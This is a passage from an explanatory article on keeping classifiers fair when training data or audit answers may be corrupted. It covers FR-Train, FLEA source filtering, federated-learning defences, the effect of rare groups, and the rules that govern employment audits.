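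FR-Train lost almost nothing, but reweighting did about as well on COMPAS. Over ten repetitions on that dataset, FR-Train's average accuracy was 0.65 and its average ratio was 0.83, both slightly below the reweighting method's results. *Responsible AI Challenges in End-to-end Machine Learning* (2021), from the same research group, calls FR-Train the only approach that achieves both high accuracy and fairness, which is too strong for COMPAS.

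Much of the benefit may come from the trusted records themselves. When Roh and colleagues trained the reweighting method on the Adult validation set alone, it reached an accuracy of 0.80 and a ratio of 0.80, not far below FR-Train's 0.81 and 0.85.

The experiments also used a relatively weak attack, since false labels don't change measured demographic parity gaps. Konstantinov and Lampert note that the evidence for FR-Train concerns specific attacks on accuracy. Jo and colleagues' group-flipping attack was a harder test and partly undid FR-Train's fairness constraint.

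FR-Train assumes its validation set is clean, and Roh and colleagues built theirs by crowdsourcing. Online workers guessed each person's label from that person's features, and the team averaged up to 11 answers per person. The resulting labels were about as accurate as an ordinary trained model's predictions, which were right 66% of the time on COMPAS and 80% on Adult. FR-Train performed nearly as well with these labels as with the true ones. But the workers judged only labels, so this procedure would not catch an invented person or a false group entry.

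The size of the validation set matters too. In a test on 2,000 synthetic records, a validation set of 5% was enough, but one of 0.1%, or about two records, made the classifier worse unless the team reduced the weight of the robustness penalty. When a group is rare, a percentage of the whole file is a poor guide to how large the validation set should be. For the employer, 5% would be 500 records, but only five would come from the minority, which is too few to show what genuine minority applicants look like.

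### Comparing data sources

An employer without any trusted records may still know where each record came from. Suppose its file combines data from five branches, at least three of which sent uncorrupted data. *FLEA* (Iofinova, Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) uses the agreement among uncorrupted sources to identify the corrupted ones. The adversary can rewrite a corrupted source completely but cannot change the others.

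FLEA filters the sources before an ordinary fair learner sees the data. It compares every pair of sources S and T on three measures:

discrepancy = max over h of | risk of h on S − risk of h on T |

disparity = max over h of | signed gap of h on S − signed gap of h on T |

disbalance = | minority share in S − minority share in T |

Here h ranges over the whole hypothesis class, and the signed gap is the minority's acceptance rate minus the majority's. The discrepancy measures how much a classifier's accuracy can differ between two sources, and the disparity measures how much its fairness can.

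The disbalance is necessary because sources with the same demographic parity gap can still give a misleading result when merged. Suppose a classifier accepts 20% of both groups in one source, where the minority makes up 1% of 10,000 people. In a second source of the same size, the minority makes up half, and the classifier accepts 80% of both groups. The gap is zero in each source, but in the merged data the classifier accepts 79% of the minority and 40% of the majority, because most minority records come from the second source.

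With five sources, the filter works as follows:

1. For each pair, FLEA adds the three measures to get a distance.
2. For each source, it lists the distances to all five sources, including the zero distance to itself, and takes the third smallest as that source's score.
3. It keeps the three sources with the lowest scores and merges their records.

An honest source is close to itself and to at least two others, so its third-smallest distance is small. If only two sources are corrupted, each can be close to itself and to the other, but its third-smallest distance is to an honest source. A corrupted source can therefore get a low score only if it closely resembles an honest one on all three measures, and then its records do little harm.

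Finding the exact maximum over all classifiers is computationally hard, so FLEA trains classifiers to approximate it. For the disparity, it trains one to predict the minority in one source and the majority in the other, giving both groups equal weight.

### What FLEA guarantees

Iofinova and colleagues prove that if more than half of the sources are honest samples from the same population, the risk and gap measured on the filtered data approach the true values for every classifier in the class. The error shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of records per source. Two corrupted sources out of five, with 40% of the records, therefore cause no permanent error. If the records were in a single merged file, an adversary controlling 1% of them could force a gap that no amount of data would remove. The protection depends on knowing which branch each record came from, so an employer loses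 it by discarding the branch names when merging its files.

The guarantee holds only if corruption is confined to a minority of sources. If a faulty online form corrupts 1% of the records in every branch, no branch is clean, so the filter has no basis for choosing among them and the limit set by α/P0 returns. If three of the five branches send the same false data, FLEA will keep those three and discard the two clean ones.

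The honest sources must also resemble each other. Suppose each differs from the target population by a total variation distance of at most s, both overall and within each group. The guarantee then allows an additional error of order s, and it holds only if 18s is less than the minority's share. For a group of 1%, s must be below about 0.06%, which few branches or regions would satisfy.

### FLEA's results

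Iofinova and colleagues randomly divided each of four datasets into five sources and corrupted two of them. They tried eleven kinds of manipulation, including reversed group entries, reversed labels and the anchoring attack of Mehrabi and colleagues. They also tried leaving the data unchanged. The protected attribute was gender. The table shows the largest demographic parity gap that any manipulation produced in a learner with a fairness penalty, averaged over ten repetitions.

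| Dataset | All sources, no filter | FLEA | Honest sources only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| COMPAS | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Drug use | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| German credit | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

FLEA performed nearly as well as a learner that knew which sources were honest. It raised worst-case accuracy by three to eight percentage points compared with using all the data.

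A second experiment used census records from 51 US states and territories as the sources, with up to 10,000 people from each. When 20 of the 51 were corrupted, filtering with FLEA reduced the worst gap from 0.27 to 0.01. Filtering was less reliable when 25 were corrupted and honest sources outnumbered corrupted ones by only one. The gap after filtering was then 0.06, compared with less than 0.01 for the honest sources alone. The racial composition of US states differs by more than the theorem allows, so FLEA can work where its formal guarantee does not apply.

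### Why rare groups are harder to compare

The smallest group in these experiments was the women in COMPAS, who make up 19% of the records. Each source contained about 190 of them. If the employer's 10,000 records were split among five branches, each branch would have only about 20 minority applicants.

With 20 minority applicants per branch, a measured acceptance rate near one half has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so the difference between two honest branches has a standard error of about 16 points. The disparity is larger because it is the maximum over all classifiers. Honest branches would look very different by chance, and FLEA might drop them and keep corrupted ones. Reducing the standard error of the difference to five points for even one classifier takes 200 minority applicants, and therefore 20,000 applicants in total, at each branch.

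Leaving the disparity out of the filter does not solve the problem. Iofinova and colleagues explain that changing the few records of a rare group barely affects the discrepancy, which counts errors over everybody. When they removed the disparity, the worst gap on the drug data rose from 0.07 to 0.11. In the census experiment with 25 corrupted sources, removing it raised accuracy by one point but increased the gap from 0.06 to 0.10. They attribute the lower accuracy with disparity included to the difficulty of estimating disparity from small samples.

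The proof is even more sensitive to rarity. FLEA adds its three measures together, so the sampling error in the disparity can mask a much smaller change that a corrupted source makes to the minority's share. Raising the share from 1% to 2% adds only 0.01 to the distance but doubles the number of minority records. To allow for this, the error bound scales as 1/(P0^1.5 × √n). A group one tenth as large therefore needs about a thousand times as many records per source for the same guarantee. With five sources, a 1% minority, a VC dimension of 1 and a failure probability of 5%, the published constants require about four trillion records per source before the bound on the gap applies. The theorem shows that filtering works in principle, but an employer can't use it to work out how much data is enough.

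### Collaborative training without shared records

Banks and hospitals often cannot share their records, so they may use federated learning to train a model together. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes, called an update, to a server. The server averages the updates and returns the new model, but it cannot run FLEA because it has no records to compare.

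A dishonest participant does not need false records either. It can train its copy to be biased and submit the result. Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues (2026), in *Fairis*, simulate such an attacker, which minimises

prediction error − strength × | difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities |.

At a low strength, the attacker's model stays accurate, so a server that looks only for inaccurate updates may accept it.

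Some servers already take fairness into account. In FairFed, for example, participants report how unfair their own models are, and those whose scores are far from the average lose influence. Trivedi and colleagues prove that an attacker can gain influence by matching the average score while remaining biased. In a calculation with two honest participants whose scores were 0.10 and 0.85, such an attacker controlled the whole average after four rounds.

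The attack was much weaker in real training. On the German credit data, the attacker's weight rose only from 34.2% to 34.9%. The honest participants there reported almost no unfairness, so the attacker had to cut its bias by about four fifths to match them. On two larger datasets, the attacker failed to match the average within 16 rounds.

Fairis instead bases each participant's weight on its own score. The score F is the local equal-opportunity gap, from 0 to 1, and participant k receives

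weight of k = (c − F of k) / sum of (c − F) over all participants,

where c is a number slightly above 1. With c = 1.01 and scores of 0.85, 0.22 and 0.18, the weights are 9%, 44% and 47%. Nobody's weight falls to zero, so the model never completely excludes a participant whose data include most of a minority.

A participant with a small weight could still dominate by sending a very large update, so the server shrinks any update longer than a fixed limit L. In each round, a participant can move the shared model by at most its weight times L, and this bound falls as the participant's reported bias rises. The team checked the proof by computer.

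### What the influence bound achieves

Trivedi and colleagues tested Fairis on German credit, Adult and a Taiwanese credit dataset, with three participants, one of them an attacker. The table compares Fairis with giving each participant a weight of one third, under the strongest attack and with c = 1.01. The last two columns show the average equal-opportunity gap of the honest participants' models.

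| Dataset | Attacker's weight under Fairis | Honest participants' gap, equal weights | Honest participants' gap, Fairis |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.5% | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Taiwanese credit | 4.8% | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Adult | 18.3% | 0.48 | 0.51 |

Fairis greatly reduced the attacker's weight, but fairness improved substantially only on the Taiwanese data. The results are averages of three runs and vary widely. As Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison also omits FairTrade, which resisted a similar attack much better than FairFed did in an earlier study.

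The strongest attack lowered the attacker's accuracy by 11 to 20 percentage points, so a server might notice it anyway. A milder attack on the Taiwanese data lowered it by less than one point, and Fairis still reduced the attacker's weight from 33% to 20%. On Adult, milder attackers received slightly more than a third of the weight because the honest participants' models were so unfair that the attackers looked fair by comparison.

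All of this assumes that participants report their scores honestly, which an attacker is unlikely to do. In the example with weights of 9%, 44% and 47%, the biased participant could report a score of 0 instead of 0.85 and raise its weight to 38%. Trivedi and colleagues say that preventing this would require proof that each participant computed its score correctly, and they leave that to future work.

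Scores can mislead even when participants report them honestly. Trivedi and colleagues construct a case in which every participant has a gap of zero but the combined population has a gap of 0.98. The reason is the same as in the earlier example, where merging two fair sources produced a gap.

Rare groups make the scores even less informative, although the experiments did not include a rare group. The German data have only 1,000 records, and the participants' models memorised their training records, so the participants reported almost perfect fairness. A branch with 2,000 applicants, 1% of them from the minority, might have four suitable minority applicants. A flexible model could memorise all four and receive a perfect score regardless of how it treated other members of the group. If the branch instead calculated the score from four new minority applicants, a single decision would change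 the minority's rate by 25 percentage points, and an honest branch could lose much of its influence through bad luck.

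## What a fairness guarantee or audit can claim for a rare group

To use these results, an employer needs real figures for both parts of the corruption-to-share ratio. Some protected groups are as rare as the minority in the hiring example, or rarer. In the 2020 US census, 1.1% of the population gave American Indian or Alaska Native as their only race, and 0.2% gave Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander. If 10,000 job applicants matched these shares, about 110 would belong to the first group and about 20 to the second.

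### Recording errors in real data

Official records can badly miscount a small group. This happens with race on US death certificates, partly because a funeral director reports it and the person who died cannot correct it. In a National Center for Health Statistics report, Arias, Heron and Hakes (2016) compared the race on death certificates with the race the same people had given in earlier surveys. For every 100 deaths recorded as American Indian or Alaska Native, there were about 140 by the survey answers, a net undercount of about 29%.

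If an employer's file missed the same proportion, only about 31 of its 10,000 records would be wrong. The error rate would be 0.3% overall but 29% within the group.

The effect on measured parity depends on who is missing. If members are missing at random, the acceptance rate measured on the remaining 79 stays about right. If the classifier accepts half the group, the measured rate rises to 70% when all the missing members are people it rejects and falls to 30% when they are all people it accepts.

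Random errors can also distort a rate when its numerator and denominator come from different sources. US death rates divide deaths from death certificates by population from the census, so deaths missing from a group's count make the group look healthier than it is. When Arias and colleagues corrected for this, an apparent survival advantage of American Indians and Alaska Natives over white Americans became a large disadvantage. An employer could make the same mistake by using applicants' own answers to count minority applicants but managers' impressions to count those invited. If managers failed to identify 29% of the invited minority applicants as minority, a true invitation rate of 50% would appear as 36%.

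Errors in the opposite direction can matter even when they are rare, because the majority is so large. For illustration, the table assumes that 0.5% of everyone else ticks the small group's box by mistake. It also includes wrong labels, at a rate taken from *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021). The paper estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across the test sets of ten widely used image, text and audio datasets.

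| Error | Group share | Overall error rate | α/P0 | Effect on the measured parity gap if errors are random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members recorded elsewhere, at the death-certificate rate | 1.1% | 0.31% | 0.29 | Almost none |
| 0.5% of everyone else recorded as members | 1.1% | 0.49% | 0.45 | Shrinks by 31% |
| 0.5% of everyone else recorded as members | 0.2% | 0.50% | 2.5 | Shrinks by 71% |
| Wrong labels | 1.1% | 3.3% | 3.0 | None |

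The ratio is a poor predictor of the effect of accidental errors. Wrong labels have the highest ratio in the table but do not affect measured demographic parity, although they would distort equal opportunity. Their ratio is 3, but the 330 wrong labels cannot all belong to the group's 110 members. Spread evenly across the dataset, they would affect about four members of the group. The ratio becomes informative when someone can direct the errors at one group, or when a faulty form does so by accident.

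### From a permitted gap to a tolerated corruption rate

Suppose the employer wants to promise an excess gap of at most 0.05 for a minority of 1%. The upper and lower bounds established earlier can be solved for the corruption rate. In Konstantinov and Lampert's Theorem 1, for example, the unavoidable excess gap is η/(2P0P1). Setting it equal to 0.05 gives

η = 0.05 × 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.00099,

or about 99 false records in a file of 100,000. At any higher rate, no learner can keep the promise for every hypothesis class and population. For the filtering learner, whose published guarantee is 4Δ, the calculation is

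α = 0.0125 × (0.01/3) / (2 − 0.0125) = 0.000021,

which allows only two false records in 100,000. The sharper bounds lie between these figures. All of them assume unlimited data.

| Basis for the limit | False records per 100,000 | What the limit means |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering learner, published guarantee | 2 | The promise holds up to here |
| Filtering learner, sharper bound | 13 | The promise holds up to here |
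| Minimising the measured gap alone, sharper bound | 26 | The promise holds up to here |
| Variation on the college example | 50 | No learner can keep the promise beyond here |
| Theorem 1 | 99 | No learner can keep the promise beyond here |

The learner that tolerates 26 false records ignores accuracy, while the filtering learner's guarantee needs a classifier that is best on both counts.

For any small group and any permitted excess gap g, minimising the measured gap works while the number of false records is below about g/2 times the number of genuine records from the group. Once it exceeds g times that number, no learner can give the guarantee. Pacific Islanders make up 0.2% of the population, so with a permitted gap of 0.05, minimising the measured gap works up to about five false records in 100,000, and no learner can give the guarantee above about ten. If 0.5% of applicants ticked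 the wrong box, there would be about 500 false records. The resulting classifier might still be fair, but nobody could use the worst-case theory to guarantee it.

### Stating the guarantee

Often the employer has already chosen a classifier and wants to certify it. The error bound is then smaller than the bound for learning a classifier, because false records can distort only one classifier's measured gap. During learning, they can make a biased classifier look fairer and a fair one look more biased at the same time. In an audit, the true gap is at most the measured gap plus the sampling error plus the largest shift that false records could cause.

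Suppose an audit file has a million records, 10,000 of them from a 1% minority, and the measured gap and the margin of sampling error are both 0.01. For the true gap to stay within a limit of 0.05, corruption can account for at most 0.03. The formula for the largest shift then allows about 31 false records per 100,000, while the looser constants in Konstantinov and Lampert's Lemma 1 allow five per 100,000.

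The employer then needs evidence that the file is this clean. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 31 records in 100,000 are false, it would have to check about 9,700 randomly chosen records and find no errors. It can support the same claim with far fewer checks by looking only at the minority. The largest possible shift equals the fraction of the group's recorded members who are false, so the employer needs to show only that this fraction is below 3%. Checking about 100 recorded members and finding no false ones is enough. Like any check of the minority's records alone, this would miss genuine members whom somebody had moved out of the group.

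A guarantee for the finished classifier could then read as follows:

"For every group that makes up at least 1% of applicants, the demographic parity gap is at most 0.05, with 95% confidence. We measured the gap on the company's own records, which may contain errors. The guarantee holds if no more than 3% of the entries for any group are false and nobody has selectively removed genuine ones."

Each condition changes what the figure of 0.05 means. If the guarantee states no minimum group size, readers may assume that it covers a group of 0.2%. The same file has a fifth as many records for that group, so the same number of false entries could do far more damage. If the employer leaves out the corruption rate, it in effect claims that its data are perfect. A gap measured on separately verified people needs no allowance for corruption, even if the training file contained many false records, because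 any bias they caused would show up in the verified sample.

An employer that tests many groups, or chooses a classifier by comparing many on the same file, needs a larger margin for sampling error but not a larger allowance for corrupted data.

### Audit rules that leave out small groups

Some official rules let auditors avoid this difficulty by omitting rare groups. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of automated tools that substantially assist hiring or promotion decisions. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, cite it as one of the laws that now require such audits. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each category of applicant, which is that category's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any category.

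Under the city's 2023 rules, the auditor may leave out of this calculation any category that makes up less than 2% of the audit data. The auditor must justify the omission and still publish the category's number of applicants and selection rate. A reader can therefore work out the missing ratio, but has to know to look for it. The audit also covers combinations of sex with race or ethnicity, so a group with 3% of applicants can fall below the threshold once the auditor separates men from women.

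The 1978 federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures use the same percentage differently. Employers with 100 or fewer staff should keep yearly counts of applicants, hires, promotions and terminations for each racial or national-origin group that exceeds 2% of the local labour force (Code of Federal Regulations, 2016). Larger employers should check at least once a year for adverse impact on each group that makes up at least 2% of the local labour force or of the relevant workforce. The usual test is the four-fifths rule, which generally treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024).

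The New York threshold lets an auditor skip one ratio for a small group, but the auditor still has the group's figures. Under the threshold in the federal guidelines, a small employer may never record those figures, so nobody can calculate the ratio later.

The Guidelines may not last long. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported in July that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission planned to rescind their interpretive parts in November 2026, effective January 2027. A separate proposal, which still had to go through public comment, covered the record-keeping parts, which contain the 2% provisions. The Justice Department concluded on June 9 that the Guidelines were unlawful, and the federal personnel office, OPM, cited that opinion when it removed references to them from its own hiring regulations. That change took effect on July 31, according to NT Lakis'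 *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*, and has little direct effect on private employers.

If the Guidelines were rescinded, employers would still be liable under Title VII, the federal statute against employment discrimination, for selection procedures that disproportionately exclude a group without a business need. In *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, the attorneys general of 14 states, including New York, maintain that such liability remains lawful and enforceable.

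### What a 2% threshold gets right and wrong

The statistical case for a threshold is that small samples produce false alarms. Suppose a tool's true selection rate is 40% for every group. The next table shows how often the four-fifths rule would wrongly flag the tool as disadvantaging the minority if the majority's measured rate is exactly 40%.

| Applicants in the audit | Minority share | Minority applicants | Chance of a false alarm |
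|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 38% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 25% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 4% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 | Negligible |

The rate of false alarms depends on the number of people in the group, and the group's percentage of the sample is a bad substitute for that number. A 2% threshold keeps a group of 20 in a small audit, although a fair tool fails a quarter of the time with a group that size. The same threshold lets an auditor drop a group of 1,000 from a large audit, where the estimate for that group would be quite precise.

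A group's percentage of the records does track its exposure to corruption, but under the threshold rule an audit may skip the small groups whose figures are easiest to falsify. If 0.1% of the records are false, they can shift the measured rate of a group just above the threshold by at most five percentage points. At their national shares, the limit is eight points for American Indians and Alaska Natives and 33 points for Pacific Islanders.

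Recording errors can also determine which groups the audit covers. If a file misses 29% of a group's members, as death certificates do for American Indians and Alaska Natives, a group whose true share is below 2.8% will appear to be below 2%. An employer could also keep a group out of the audit by deliberately undercounting it.

The Guidelines include a better way to handle small numbers. The version on an archived Department of Labor web page allows an agency to consider evidence from a longer period, or from similar use of the procedure elsewhere, when the numbers are too small to be reliable. Pooling five years of records reduces sampling error, but if the same faulty form produced all of them, the corruption-to-share ratio stays the same. Evidence from other employers may then be more useful, provided their applicants are comparable.

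Auditors could also keep small groups in the report and widen the stated range. For 100 minority applicants with a measured acceptance rate of 50%, sampling error accounts for about ten points in each direction, and a corruption rate of 0.1% can add as many as nine more. The resulting range of 31% to 69% cannot show that the tool is fair, but it gives readers a reason to ask for a verified sample, which they would not have if the report omitted the group.

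### Corrupted answers instead of corrupted records

A company may also lie to outside auditors about its model's decisions. Ajarra and Basu studied this problem in September 2026. Their auditor has a pool of people whose groups are known and asks the company how its model would treat them, in order to estimate the largest difference in acceptance rates between any two groups.

In each question, the auditor presents one person from every group, and the owner reveals only the differences between the model's decisions. With two groups, the answer is 1 if the model accepts only the person from group A, −1 if it accepts only the person from group B, and 0 if it accepts both or neither. The average answer equals the difference between the groups' acceptance rates, however the auditor pairs people up. Withholding the individual decisions makes it harder for the auditor to copy the model.

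To ask fewer questions, the auditor starts with every pattern of answers that the owner's type of model could produce. It asks only about combinations of people on which the remaining patterns disagree, then discards the patterns that each answer contradicts. One false answer could therefore permanently eliminate the true pattern.

The robust version replaces each question with a vote:

1. Before the audit, the auditor defines a neighbourhood of similar combinations around each combination of people.
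2. When it needs an answer, it draws R combinations at random from the neighbourhood and asks about all of them.
3. It uses the most common answer.

The owner may falsify each answer with probability at most p, even if it takes all earlier questions into account. Let ρ be the largest probability that a neighbour's honest answer differs from the one the auditor wants. The chance that an answer misleads the vote is then at most β = p + ρ − pρ, and the number of repetitions is

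R = 2 ln(2N/δ) / (1 − 2β)²,

rounded up, where N is the number of questions an honest owner would have to answer and δ is the permitted failure probability. With N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the auditor needs 34 repetitions when β is 0.1 and 530 when it is 0.4. The method fails when β reaches one half. Ajarra and Basu state that β stays below one half whenever p does, but this also requires fairly uniform neighbourhoods: with p = 0.4 and ρ = 0.2, β is 0.52.

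In a test on COMPAS with a linear model, the model's owner falsified answers with probability 0.4. The robust auditor's error in estimating the gap rose only from 0.019 to 0.021. For an auditor that tried to reconstruct the whole model, the error rose from 0 to 0.074, and the owner hid the unfairness in one run out of five.

An audit can tolerate 40% false answers, even though the limits for training data are a few false records in 10,000, because the two adversaries have very different powers. Someone who corrupts training data can assign every false record to the rare group, so the damage grows as α/P0. In the audit, every question includes one person from each group, and the owner can falsify at most a fraction p of the answers on average, wherever the auditor looks. The group's share does not appear in the bound on the number of questions. Repeating questions also helps, unlike collecting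 more training data from the same source, because most answers in each neighbourhood are still honest.

The protection depends on the owner lying less than half the time. A company that controls its own answers has no obvious reason to stay below that limit. It could run a fair model for the auditor and a biased one for real applicants, and repeating the questions would not reveal the difference. An auditor could guard against this only by comparing the answers with decisions real applicants received.

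The auditor's pool must also be accurate. If half the people listed as minority members belong to the majority, even an honest owner's answers will describe the wrong people, and the corruption-to-share ratio matters again. Neighbourhoods are also difficult to build when the group is rare. With only 100 minority members in the pool, few will closely resemble any given one, so the auditor must either ask the owner about the same few people repeatedly or include less similar people, which raises ρ.
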